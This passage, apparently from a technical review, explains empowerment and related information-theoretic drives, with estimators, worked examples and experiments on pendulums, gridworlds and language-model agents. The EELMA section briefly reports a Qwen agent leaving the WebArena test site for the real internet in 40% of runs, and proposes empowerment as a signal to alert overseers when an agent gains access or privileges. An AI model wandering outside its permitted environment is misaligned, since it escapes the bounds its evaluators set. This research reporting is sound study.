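Rounding an agent's position makes its empowerment finite, but can also make empowerment differ between positions that are really equivalent. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 along a uniform line, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. From 1.5 it can move to 1.3 or 1.7, which round to different numbers, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. From 1.0 it can move to 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so it has none.

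Most methods add noise to the outcomes of actions, so two actions count as different only to the extent that their results can be told apart despite the noise. If the noise reflects the real limits of a robot's sensors, it adds no new assumption. In a simulation, however, the designer has to choose the noise.

The method in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* keeps the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm but estimates each action sequence's score from a random sample of its outcomes. The algorithm compares every sample with the predictions for all the other sequences, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of sequences. With three actions, a horizon of five steps and 100 samples per sequence, each round takes almost 6 million comparisons for a single state.

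Jung and colleagues also had the agent learn its forward model. They estimated how each action changes each coordinate of the state using Gaussian process regression, which gives a margin of error with each prediction. To predict several steps ahead, the agent started each step from its average prediction for the previous one. This method is fast. It understates the uncertainty, but the effect is small over the three to five steps they used.

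Jung and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up enough energy. Engineers usually obtain this behaviour by rewarding the agent for reaching the top. An agent that greedily maximized empowerment swung the pendulum up and balanced it without any reward. Jung and colleagues also applied the method to riding a bicycle and to a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint. The states that engineers usually choose as goals in these tasks had high empowerment. Failure states had little or none because, for example, nothing the rider does after a fall makes a difference.

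The top is attractive because small pushes have large effects there. If a one-meter pendulum balanced upright is pushed briefly, gravity increases the displacement. Half a second later, the pendulum has moved about 2.3 times as far as the same push would have moved it from the hanging position, where gravity pulls it back. A weak motor can therefore produce a wider range of results from the top.

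#### The Gaussian channel

The sampling method was too slow to run on a robot as it moved. In 2012 Salge, Glackin and Polani proposed a faster approximation, which treats the result of an action as a linear function of the action plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Standard matrix methods then split the agent's influence into separate channels, each with a gain $g_i$ that measures how strongly it amplifies an action relative to the noise. The agent has a limited amount of power $P$, and its empowerment is

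$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P} \; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + g_i P_i)$$

where $P_i$ is the power it puts into channel $i$. The best allocation, known as water-filling, starts with the channel that has the highest gain. When the return from adding power there falls to the level of the next-best channel, it divides the additional power between them, and so on.

The power limit can change which state is best. Suppose an agent has one channel with a gain of 8 in state A and two channels with a gain of 3 each in state B.

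| | Empowerment with power 1 | Empowerment with power 10 |
|---|---|---|
| State A: one channel with gain 8 | 1.58 bits | 3.17 bits |
| State B: two channels with gain 3 | 1.32 bits | 4.00 bits |

A weak agent prefers A, where its limited resources have the most effect, while a strong agent prefers B. Salge and colleagues found a similar reversal in the pendulum. With a weak motor it swung up and balanced, but with a stronger one it could stay at the bottom, because a new region of high empowerment had appeared there. An agent with a strong motor can reach most positions from the bottom, so it has less need to balance. The balancing that made the pendulum a popular demonstration therefore depends on the motor strength the designer chooses.

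The approximation also blurs sudden changes, such as a box coming within reach, because it treats the effects of actions as linear and smooth. Exact empowerment is especially good at detecting such changes.

#### Sensitivity to weak actions

In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) explain more generally why maximizing empowerment leads agents to unstable positions. They consider an agent whose actions are weak compared with the natural motion of the system. To calculate how much a small push at each moment would change the state later, they multiply the effects of the steps in between. These sensitivities form a matrix that defines a Gaussian channel, and water-filling gives its capacity. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore moves toward the states where the system is most sensitive to the agent's actions.

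Different parts of the matrix give different measures. The part that relates a series of pushes to the final state gives ordinary empowerment. Relating one push to a state in the distant future gives a version of the Lyapunov exponents restricted to the directions that the agent can control. Physicists use Lyapunov exponents to measure how quickly nearby paths diverge. Relating one push to the whole path that follows gives a variant of causal entropic forcing, a 2013 proposal by Wissner-Gross and Freer that agents should maximize the variety of their future paths. The original proposal includes variety that the agent doesn't cause, whereas the variant counts only variety due to the agent's first action.

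With a horizon of half a second, all three measures brought a single pendulum upright, ordinary empowerment in about 13 seconds and the other two in about 10. The agent used the motor's full strength at first and then needed only tiny corrections. Ordinary empowerment also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a moving cart. Tiomkin and colleagues supplied the equations of motion in these experiments, though they suggest an agent could estimate the sensitivities from data.

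A greedy agent with a half-second horizon can swing up a pendulum even though the maneuver takes 13 seconds. Salge and colleagues noticed that on its way up the pendulum passes through regions with less empowerment than it had before. A moving pendulum can't stop at a peak in empowerment, so its momentum carries it past and it can then climb toward a higher one. A robot in a maze would have stopped at the earlier peak because it can always stay where it is. Salge and colleagues consider it an open question which systems are carried past such peaks as the pendulum is. Success with pendulums is therefore weak evidence that greedy empowerment would work for a robot that can stand still.

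### Learning to estimate empowerment

The methods described so far need either a manageable list of action sequences or a formula for how the world responds, and an agent that sees its world through a camera has neither. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has more than $10^{120}$ possible forms.

*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Mohamed and Rezende, reverses the question. Instead of asking how well the agent's actions predict the final state, it asks how well one could work out the actions from the final state. Mutual information is symmetric, so the answer is the same:

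$$I(A;S'|s) = H(A|s) - H(A|S',s)$$

Here $A$ is a sequence of actions, $s$ the starting state and $S'$ the final state. The first term is easy to calculate because the agent chooses its own actions. The second term depends on $p(a|s',s)$, the true probability that the agent took sequence $a$ given where it started and ended, which is usually unknown.

Mohamed and Rezende replace this probability with a guess, $q(a|s',s)$, which comes from a neural network called a decoder. A Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative, so on average the guess can't give the actual actions a higher log-probability than the true distribution does:

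$$\mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(a|s',s)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|s',s)]$$

The left side is $-H(A|S',s)$. Putting the right side in its place gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

$$I(A;S'|s) \;\ge\; H(A|s) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(a|s',s)]$$

The two sides are equal when the decoder's guesses match the true probabilities.

If the robot at the closed door uses both actions equally often, and the second opens the door half the time, the mutual information is 0.311 bits. Suppose the decoder assigns probability 1 to the second action when the door is open, and 1/2 to each action when it is shut. The door is shut three quarters of the time, so the average log-probability is $0.75 \times (-1) = -0.75$, and the bound is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$ bits. A better decoder would assign 2/3 to the first action and 1/3 to the second when the door is shut, which would raise the bound to the true 0.311 bits.

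Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from the agent's past experience to identify the actions taken in each episode from its start and end. Then the agent shifts probability toward action sequences that the decoder can identify, which replaces the maximization step in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Another part of the system learns to output the resulting empowerment estimate directly for any state. Because the decoder predicts the sequence one action at a time, computation grows in proportion to the horizon instead of exponentially. This method requires only examples of what happened, not a formula for the probability of each outcome.

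Mohamed and Rezende first tested the method in rooms with at most 400 locations, small enough to calculate empowerment exactly. The estimates, made from images alone with a horizon of five steps, peaked in the same places as the exact values. In a world of two connected rooms, the correlation between estimated and exact values rounded to 1.00. For a greedy agent, this agreement matters more than the exact number of bits, because the agent only compares states.

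The next experiments used scenes too large for an exact calculation. In a room with a locked door, empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall to hold back the flow. In a physics simulation, the agent, a rolling ball, learned to escape a predator. The behaviour is sensible in each case, but there were no exact values to check the estimates against. A weak decoder underestimates a state's empowerment, so an agent could avoid a place merely because the decoder had little training data from it.

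These scenes mostly used a small set of discrete actions. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017), by Karl, Soelch and colleagues, extended the approach to continuous actions and unknown dynamics. The learned policy reliably swung up a pendulum.

### Estimating the empowerment of language model agents

Some newer estimators replace the decoder with a contrastive method, which learns to distinguish what actually happened from what might have happened at another time. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies such a method to programs in which a language model chooses actions, such as clicking on a link or calling a software tool, based on a written description of its situation. Counting fails here because the same situation can be described in many ways. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located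 at x=1, y=2" would count as two different states.

Song and colleagues' system, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then learns two scores. One rates how well a later observation $o_*$ fits the current observation $o$, and the other how well it fits the current observation together with the action $a$. For training, the system has to pick out the observation that really followed from a set that includes observations from other runs. The estimate is the average difference between the scores:

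$$\widehat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o,a)^\top\psi(o_*) - \phi(o)^\top\psi(o_*)\big]$$

The functions $\phi$ and $\psi$ are neural networks. With enough training and enough alternatives to choose from, each score approaches the logarithm of how much more likely the later observation is than usual. Subtracting one score from the other leaves the part due to the action.

Unlike the earlier estimators, EELMA measures effective empowerment, so it doesn't search for the best way to choose actions. This suits its purpose of evaluating agents without writing tasks for them. Song and colleagues propose that agents with more effective empowerment are more capable in general. They base this on a theorem that relates empowerment to average reward. The theorem assumes that rewards are spread uniformly at random over the states of the world. So although the measure needs no list of goals, interpreting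 it as capability assumes that all kinds of outcome are equally likely to be goals.

#### Tests in games

The first tests used two games, a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly in these games. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the direct values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across versions (1 would mean both ranked the states identically). When they randomly reworded the descriptions, direct counting had a typical error of 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 bits in the puzzle, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 bits for EELMA.

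Whether an agent was instructed to reason before acting affected its empowerment as well as its score. Without that instruction, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Song and colleagues calculated the channel capacity with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The agents fell short of it, meaning that they had options they failed to use, and adding boxes or disks widened the gap.

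#### Tests on websites and with software tools

The next test used WebArena, a set of tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. Song and colleagues compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. On three of the four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Simpler measures of variety in an agent's behavior did worse, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.16.

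The reward in these comparisons shrinks with every step, so it depends on speed as well as success. On the copy of Reddit, o3 completed 17% of the tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but GPT-4o was faster and so had the higher reward. GPT-4o also had the higher empowerment, 0.71 bits against 0.39, so empowerment ranked the two models in the same order as reward but in the opposite order to completion rate.

An agent can strongly influence what it observes without being good at anything useful. Qwen had high empowerment on the Reddit tasks but did badly at them. In 40% of its runs it had left the test site for the real internet, where its clicks led to many different irrelevant pages. Song and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen model on τ-bench, a customer service test. On airline tasks, both reward and empowerment rose with model size, with empowerment going from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. On retail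 tasks, where all three models failed at least 93% of the time, the smaller models had more empowerment. They kept inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages.

EELMA may be more useful for finding important moments within a run. Song and colleagues changed a website so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in before it could start its task. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The average estimate was 0.268 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. Nothing in the calculation identified logging in as important. The difference came mainly from the password, since a correct username alone doesn't give access. True values can't be negative, so the second figure also gives an idea of the error in the estimates. Song and colleagues suggest that such a measure could alert people when an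 agent gains access or privileges, without a list of what to look for.

### Combining empowerment with a reward

Empowerment can replace a reward when success means staying in control. A fallen cyclist and an agent in lava have both failed at their task and lost their options. But Salge and colleagues point out that an agent that maximizes empowerment won't seek out a desired state if that state has low empowerment. For example, it would swing a pendulum up even if the engineer wanted the pendulum to hang still.

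The simplest remedy is to add the two quantities. Suppose a robot should spend the night at a charger in a dead end, where its one-step empowerment is 1 bit, instead of in an open room, where it is 2.32 bits. Its designer gives it 1 point for each step it spends at the charger and $\lambda$ points for each bit of empowerment. The robot then gets $1 + \lambda$ points per step at the charger and $2.32\lambda$ in the room, so it will prefer the charger only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.76. The designer no longer has to rate every situation by hand, but still has to choose $\lambda$.

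Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya developed a general version of this approach in 2019. In standard reinforcement learning, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Their unified Bellman principle adds empowerment to the equation, with parameters that set the balance between reward and empowerment. On simulated robots, their methods outperformed leading reward-only methods early in training, when an agent has seen few rewards and needs some other basis for preferring one state to another. By the end of training, their performance was competitive with those methods.

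Empowerment can also protect an agent that already has a task, as process empowerment did in the hallway and on the racetrack. This protection helps when the controller pursuing the task is unreliable, but it hinders the agent if the task requires entering a dead end.

Mohamed and Rezende mention a combination that avoids this conflict. Instead of rewarding the agent for having empowerment, the designer rewards it for each change:

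$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathfrak{E}(s') - \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward and $\gamma$, a number below 1, is the discount per step. The robot receives a bonus when it enters the room and loses it when it leaves for the charger. Over an unlimited run, the discounted extra terms cancel except for $-\mathfrak{E}(s_0)$, which depends only on where the robot started, so they add the same amount to every possible course of action. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best. The bonuses can speed up learning by giving the agent feedback before it first reaches the charger. But if the original reward has no term for sleeping patients, adding empowerment in this way won't make the hospital robot take the longer corridor.

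## Relevant information and the other informational drives

Empowerment measures the part of the perception-action loop that runs from an agent's actions to its sensors. Information also flows from the world through the sensors into the choice of action, and an animal uses energy to process it. Daniel Polani and colleagues based another measure, relevant information, on this energy use. It is the least that an agent must know about its situation to reach a given level of reward.

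### Information as a biological cost

Living things share a few general mechanisms, such as the genetic code and the use of the molecule ATP to supply energy. Polani's position paper *Information: Currency of life?* (2009) proposes that biology may also have general principles based on Shannon's concept of information.

The case for such principles starts with the energy that senses and brains use. *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour* (van Dijk, 2013) reports that the eye accounts for 10% of a resting fly's energy use, and the brain for about 20% of a person's. An animal that takes in more information than it needs wastes energy, so the parsimony hypothesis holds that selection should reduce its senses and brain to what its way of life requires. The accompanying effectiveness hypothesis holds that selection should also favor animals that use their spare capacity.

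*Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* (Niven, Anderson and Laughlin, 2007) measured how much energy the light-sensing cells of four fly species use to transmit information. In brighter light, the cells transmitted more information and used more energy. But even in complete darkness, a cell used energy at about 20% of its maximum rate to maintain its resting voltage, so the energy used per bit fell as the cell transmitted more. A fly can therefore save only some of this energy by using its eyes less. Saving the rest requires smaller or slower eyes, which take generations to evolve.

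A single light-sensing cell in a toad's eye can respond to one photon, and a viper's heat organs can detect a difference of 0.003 degrees. Parsimony seems to have played no part in senses this sharp, but van Dijk points to animals whose senses have degenerated, such as blind cavefish and moths that have lost their hearing. These losses would be surprising if sharp senses took no resources to maintain. *Investments in photoreceptors compete with investments in optics to determine eye design* gives a less extreme example. An eye whose photoreceptors are spaced to match the resolving power of its lens doesn't use resources on detail that the lens can't deliver.

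The neuroscientist Horace Barlow predicted that the brain would strip redundancy from sensory messages, but later withdrew the prediction, partly because the brain has many more neurons at its higher levels than at its lower ones. In van Dijk's view, this redundancy makes parsimony more important, because each bit the brain keeps takes more resources when it is repeated. The brain can represent what matters many times over and still discard what doesn't.

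The comparison with a currency is limited because information, unlike energy, is not additive, as Polani (2020) points out in *Information and decision-making*. If someone sets both switches of a staircase light at random, the position of either switch alone gives zero bits about whether the light is on, but the two positions together give a full bit. An animal therefore can't value two cues separately and add the results, as it can with the calories in two meals.

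### The least an agent needs to know

Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, combines the cost of information with an ordinary reward function. In this model, $S$ is the state of the world, which the agent can observe completely, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The mutual information $I(S;A)$ measures how much the agent's choices depend on the state. Relevant information is the smallest value that still allows an expected reward of at least $v$:

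$$\min_{\pi} I(S;A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi}(S)] \ge v$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from state $s$ onward if it follows $\pi$.

Suppose food is behind one of four doors, each equally likely, and an animal may open only one. To succeed every time, it has to know which of the four it is, which takes 2 bits. If it picks at random, it succeeds a quarter of the time and needs no information. For a success rate $q$ in between, the minimum is

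$$I = 2 - H(q) - (1-q)\log_2 3$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$. For 90% success this gives $2 - 0.47 - 0.16 = 1.37$ bits.

| Success rate | Information needed |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 bits |
| 50% | 0.21 bits |
| 75% | 0.79 bits |
| 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 100% | 2 bits |

The first 0.21 bits double the animal's chance of eating, while the last 0.63 bits raise it by only ten percentage points. If sensing takes a lot of resources, an animal that accepts occasional mistakes may do better overall than one that avoids them all.

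The minimum also depends on the kind of mistakes the animal makes. At 90% success, it needs 1.37 bits if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong doors. If it always errs by opening the next door along, it uses 1.53 bits to get the same number of meals, because its errors also depend on where the food is.

To find the cheapest policy, Polani uses the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, this time to minimize mutual information instead of maximizing it. The solution has the form

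$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{p(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{Z(s)}$$

where $p(a)$ is how often the agent takes the action overall, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking it in state $s$, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\beta$ sets how much information the agent will spend on reward. If a meal is worth 1, the animal opens the right door with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)$, which is 90% when $\beta$ is about 3.3. In longer tasks, the value of an action depends on how well the agent will choose later, so the algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the values. Nobody had proved that this procedure always converges, though van Dijk found that it did in practice.

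An agent's surroundings can reduce the information it needs to choose its actions. In one of van Dijk's examples, an agent on a walled grid has to reach a goal from a random starting cell. If the goal is in the northwest corner, the agent needs only 0.35 bits per step to take a shortest path, because from most cells it can go north or west with the same fixed probabilities. If the goal is in the center, it needs 1.19 bits per step, because it has to know which side of the goal it is on.

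An agent that senses nothing can reach a goal in the northwest corner by moving north or west at random, because the walls stop it from going too far. Its average reward is 0.67, where immediate arrival is worth 1 and each step of delay takes off 5%. With the goal in the center, a blind agent can do no better than wander, and its average reward is 0.13. Polani relates such savings in sensing to morphological computation, the idea that a suitable body and environment can do part of a brain's work.

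Relevant information depends entirely on the reward. Without one, every policy is good enough, including ignoring the world, so the agent needs no information. Empowerment needs no reward, and an agent maximizes it instead of minimizing it. The two drives can still lead to similar behavior. The agent in Salge and colleagues' block world rearranged its surroundings to gain options. Van Dijk's extension of relevant information, which includes the future informational effects of present actions, could produce a drive to simplify the environment, for example by clearing obstacles.

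### What other agents give away

An agent that uses information to choose its actions also reveals that information. Mutual information is symmetric, so if the food's location provides 1.37 bits about which door an animal will open, the door it opens provides 1.37 bits about the food's location. Salge and Polani introduced the term digested information for this in 2011.

The animal may have worked out where the food is from many faint smells, sounds and tracks, most of which had nothing to do with food. It chooses among only four doors, and it gains by making that choice depend on the food's location and little else. The choice therefore carries concentrated information about where the food is, so another animal looking for the same food may learn more by watching the first one than by examining some other part of its surroundings.

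Salge and Polani tested this in a simulated world of 25 by 25 cells, with food in one of them. Each agent could see up to two cells away and kept an estimate of how likely each cell was to contain the food. It always made the move it expected to reduce its uncertainty most. One move by an agent carried about 0.1 bits of information about the food's location, while the content of a single cell carried about 0.01 bits. A move has four possible values and a cell only two, but this explains only a factor of two in the roughly tenfold difference. Agents that could see further found the food sooner, and their moves carried more information.

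In the next experiment, the agents could also see the last move of any agent nearby. They adjusted their estimates using statistics about how solitary agents move when the food is in a given place. The average search took 76 turns without this ability, about 65 in a group of 10, and 48.9 in a group of 95. An agent that looks only for food can't average less than 57.6 turns, because each move reveals at most five new cells. Agents in the larger groups must therefore have got information from others that they couldn't have found in time alone. They couldn't look for a crowd around the food, because agents that found it became invisible.

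Searches became slower again in groups of more than about 100, possibly because the agents treated each other's moves as independent evidence when they were reacting to one another, so a misleading move could spread. The benefit also depends on the agents having similar goals, since an agent that needs water learns little from the movements of one that needs food.

### Evolving a sensor

Selection for parsimony explains why animals lose senses they don't need, but it doesn't explain as easily why they gain new ones. Klyubin and colleagues suggested in 2008 that empowerment could guide the evolution of new senses. A better sensor lets an agent perceive more of the effects of its actions, and one can measure this improvement without waiting to see whether the agent's descendants survive.

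The simulated agent lived on an infinite grid and could stay in place or move to one of the four adjacent cells. A source on the grid gave off a signal that weakened with distance. The agent had up to 20 detectors at fixed positions around it, each no more than ten cells away along either axis. Its sensor indicated only which detector was receiving the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and removed detectors at random, then kept the layouts that scored highest on four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each detector.

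The agent could reach 41 cells in four steps, but a sensor with 20 detectors has only 20 possible readings, so empowerment could not exceed $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. The best layouts used these readings to tell as many destinations apart as possible.

For agents up to 11 cells from the source, the best detectors formed a compact cluster, which indicated the agent's approximate position relative to the source. From 12 cells outward they formed an arc, which indicated only the direction of the source. This is probably because the detectors can surround the source only when it is close enough. Arcs also appeared in the populations closer in, but with lower empowerment than the clusters. Klyubin and colleagues had not built either kind of sensor into the model. When they evolved the agent's actions for a fixed sensor instead, the best solutions varied much more.

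Empowerment thus selected a useful sense without a specified task, but it gave no reason to prefer a small sensor to a larger one that worked equally well. That preference came from the penalty, whose size Klyubin and colleagues describe as arbitrary.

Sharper senses could also evolve without empowerment. According to van Dijk, even a sensor reduced to the minimum for one task carries some extra information, which he calls concomitant information. An animal can use this information to start exploiting a new food or habitat, and its new way of life then favors a better sensor. The simulation therefore shows that selection for empowerment could produce new senses, but not that such selection is necessary.

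### Other drives in the same building

Researchers have proposed several other drives that an agent can compute without a task reward. To compare them, suppose a robot with four buttons on its body has to choose one of five rooms and stay there. It knows how everything in the building works, except that it has never seen the picture in the gallery.

| Room | What the robot senses at each step | What its buttons do |
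|---|---|---|
| Workshop | Which of four lamps is on | Each turns on a different lamp |
| Television room | One of 16 patterns, at random | Nothing |
| Clock room | The numbers 1 to 8, in order | Nothing |
| Gallery | The same picture every time, one of eight | Nothing |
| Dark room | Darkness | Nothing |

A robot that maximizes one-step empowerment chooses the workshop, where it has 2 bits. It has none in the other rooms.

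Predictive information, which Ay and colleagues proposed as a drive in 2008, measures how much an agent's past sensor readings tell about its future ones:

$$I(S_{\text{past}}; S_{\text{future}})$$

Predictive information is high when the readings are varied but follow a pattern. Over a long stay in the clock room, all eight numbers appear equally often and each one determines the next, so predictive information is 3 bits. It is zero in the television room, where one pattern doesn't help predict the next, and in the dark room, where nothing changes. In the workshop, the robot can get 2 bits by turning on the lamps in a fixed order. A robot that maximizes predictive information therefore prefers the clock room, even though it can't influence the clock.

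This drive replaces reward with the assumption that a rich and regular stream of sensations is worth having, whatever causes it. The result also depends on whether one calculates it from long-run frequencies or, as Biehl and colleagues do, from the agent's current beliefs. A robot that already knows which number the clock is showing has no uncertainty about later numbers, so their formula gives the clock room a score of zero.

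Information gain measures how much an agent expects to learn. If $\Theta$ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, the value of a series of actions $a$ is

$$I(S_{\text{future}}; \Theta \mid a)$$

This is one way to formalize curiosity. The robot chooses the gallery, where its first look at the picture gives it 3 bits. After that, it has nothing left to learn in any room, so it has no reason to prefer one to another. Empowerment doesn't run out in this way, since it stays at 2 bits in the workshop however well the robot knows the lamps.

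An agent that maximizes information gain needs a list of possible worlds and a probability for each, which determine what it can learn. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) describe a person who doesn't know that a television is showing pure noise and keeps watching in the hope of learning something. A robot whose list includes pure noise would gradually become convinced that this is what it is seeing and lose interest, but a robot that assumes there must be a pattern might never stop watching. The drive also gives every bit of information equal value, so 3 bits about a picture are worth as much as 3 bits about the location of the fire exit.

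Some evidence suggests that animals value information for its own sake. Moreno-Bote and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys gave up part of a reward to get information that could not change the outcome. The monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to informative cues much as they did to juice. These findings are hard to explain if animals want only food and drink. However, they don't show that information gain is the fundamental drive, since curiosity could have evolved because information usually helps animals get food.

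### Free energy and preferred observations

The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, starts from the fact that living things can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. An organism stays alive by avoiding observations that would be surprising for an organism of its kind, such as a very high body temperature. Active inference applies this idea to behavior. The agent favors the policy with the lowest expected free energy, which, for a single step, is

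$$G_\pi = D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(o|\pi)\,\|\,P(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s|\pi)}\big[H(P(o|s))\big]$$

Here $Q(o|\pi)$ is the probability of each observation $o$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$, and $P(o)$ describes the observations it prefers. The divergence between them is called risk. The other term, ambiguity, measures how uncertain the observations would remain if the agent knew the state of the world, $s$.

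Suppose the robot's preferences give darkness a probability of 0.9 and each of the four lamps 0.025. In the dark room, risk is $\log_2(1/0.9) = 0.15$ bits. In the workshop, a robot that presses its buttons at random sees each lamp a quarter of the time, and risk is $\log_2(0.25/0.025) = 3.32$ bits. Ambiguity is zero in both rooms. The robot therefore chooses the dark room. It won't enter the other three rooms, because its preferences give their readings a probability of zero, which makes the risk infinite.

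Now suppose the preferences give darkness a probability of 0.1 and each lamp 0.225, while the robot's buttons, its sensors and the building stay the same. Risk becomes 3.32 bits in the dark room and 0.15 bits in the workshop, so the robot chooses the workshop. The choice therefore depends on what the robot prefers to observe. The same is true of people, although critics often object that the free energy principle would make them shut themselves in a dark room if they had food and water there.

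The preferred observations thus largely serve as a reward function. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, compares them to the set points of homeostasis but acknowledges that in computer models they behave much like an ad hoc reward. Biehl and colleagues describe them as externally specified and note that one could add the same term to any of the other drives.

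Defenders can answer that evolution gives an animal its preferences, so nobody has to write them down. In some versions, the agent has no separate list of preferences, because the model it uses to predict the world already describes what is normal for it. But a designer building a robot still has to supply that model. Klyubin and colleagues' complaint about homeostasis, that the mechanism is general but the choice of variables is not, applies here too.

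Without preferences, minimizing expected free energy comes close to maximizing empowerment. Kiefer explains that it then amounts to maximizing the information that observations carry about the state of the world. In the workshop, the robot's actions determine that state, so this is the same as maximizing its influence on what it sees. In the television room, the two goals differ if the robot's model treats each pattern as a state of the world that the screen reveals. The television then offers 4 bits and the workshop only 2, so the robot would watch television, although it has no empowerment there.

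Biehl and colleagues also separated the methods active inference uses to form beliefs and select actions from the goal usually presented with them, low expected free energy. They found that an agent can use the same methods to pursue empowerment, predictive information or information gain instead. Evidence that brains make inferences as active inference describes would therefore not show which of these drives they have.

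### Maximum occupancy

The maximum occupancy principle reverses the usual relation between exploration and reward. Instead of exploring in order to find food, an animal eats in order to go on moving and exploring. The agent tries to make its future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(H(\pi(\cdot|s_t)) + \alpha\,H(p(\cdot|s_t,a_t))\Big)\right]$$

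The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The discount $\gamma$ gives more weight to the near future.

With $\alpha = 1$, the robot chooses the television room. Pressing its four buttons at random gives it 2 bits per step in any room, and the television adds 4 more bits. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge this as a paradox of the principle and illustrate it with a gambler who never leaves a roulette wheel that offers a huge variety of bets. With $\alpha = 0$, only the actions count, and the robot has no preference among the rooms.

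Behavior that looks purposeful appears when some states leave the agent with only one option. Suppose the robot has to recharge in another room and can do nothing once its battery is flat. A flat battery would make its entropy zero at every later step, so the robot gives up some variety now to go to the charger. Moreno-Bote and colleagues show something similar in a simulated four-legged robot whose run ends if it falls. The robot turned, walked and jumped when it maximized occupancy, but eventually did little except run to the right when it was rewarded for moving that way.

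Kiefer argues that the principle contains a hidden preference for survival. In these simulations, the designer chose to make death a state in which nothing varies. When a real organism dies, the boundary between its body and its surroundings breaks down and its matter disperses, which raises entropy. An agent that only maximized entropy should therefore seek death. The simulated agent avoids it only because the model separates the agent's actions from the rest of the world and counts a dead agent as having no actions.

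Moreno-Bote and colleagues deny that such terminal states are a reward in disguise. They argue that an infinite penalty for dying would make an agent stay as far from danger as possible, always in the same way, while an agent that maximizes occupancy behaves in as many ways as it safely can. The behavior does differ, but this doesn't answer Kiefer's objection, because someone still has to decide which states are terminal.

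The evidence that this principle produces more varied behavior than its rivals is also limited. Kiefer notes that the experiments comparing it with empowerment and active inference let the agents observe the whole state of the world, which removes the uncertainty that active inference is designed to deal with. In one of the two studies, the default setting also gave weight only to the variety of actions, not of states.

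### One formula for several drives

Kiefer treats empowerment, active inference and maximum occupancy as forms of constrained entropy maximization. Each pushes the agent toward variety but restricts which variety counts. In empowerment, variety counts only if it depends on the agent's actions. In active inference, observations should fit the agent's model of what is normal for it. For maximum occupancy, Kiefer takes the constraint to be that the agent survives and can still act. On this account, the drives differ mainly in their constraints, which contain the assumptions about good outcomes.

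Moreno-Bote and colleagues derive approximate versions of the drives from the occupancy formula by changing $\alpha$. A large positive value, with $s$ standing for the agent's beliefs, gives information gain. A large positive value with an added reward for preferred states gives the free energy principle. A negative value makes unpredictable transitions unattractive and approximates empowerment.

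The approximation can fail badly. With $\alpha = -1$, the television room scores $2 - 4 = -2$ bits per step, so the robot correctly avoids it. But the dark room and the workshop both score 2 bits, although empowerment is zero in the dark room and 2 bits in the workshop. This happens because the formula depends on how many buttons the robot presses, not on whether they do anything. The two measures agree only where different actions lead to different states.

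Moreno-Bote and colleagues prefer entropy to mutual information because entropy is additive over time. The entropy of a path equals the entropy of its first half plus the average entropy of its second half, given where the first half ended. An agent can therefore calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow, with no fixed end point. The mutual information between a path's actions and its states generally can't be split this way. Mohamed and Rezende avoided the problem by treating each state's empowerment as a reward, which does add up over time, but they still had to choose a horizon.

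## Tests of the empowerment hypothesis in people

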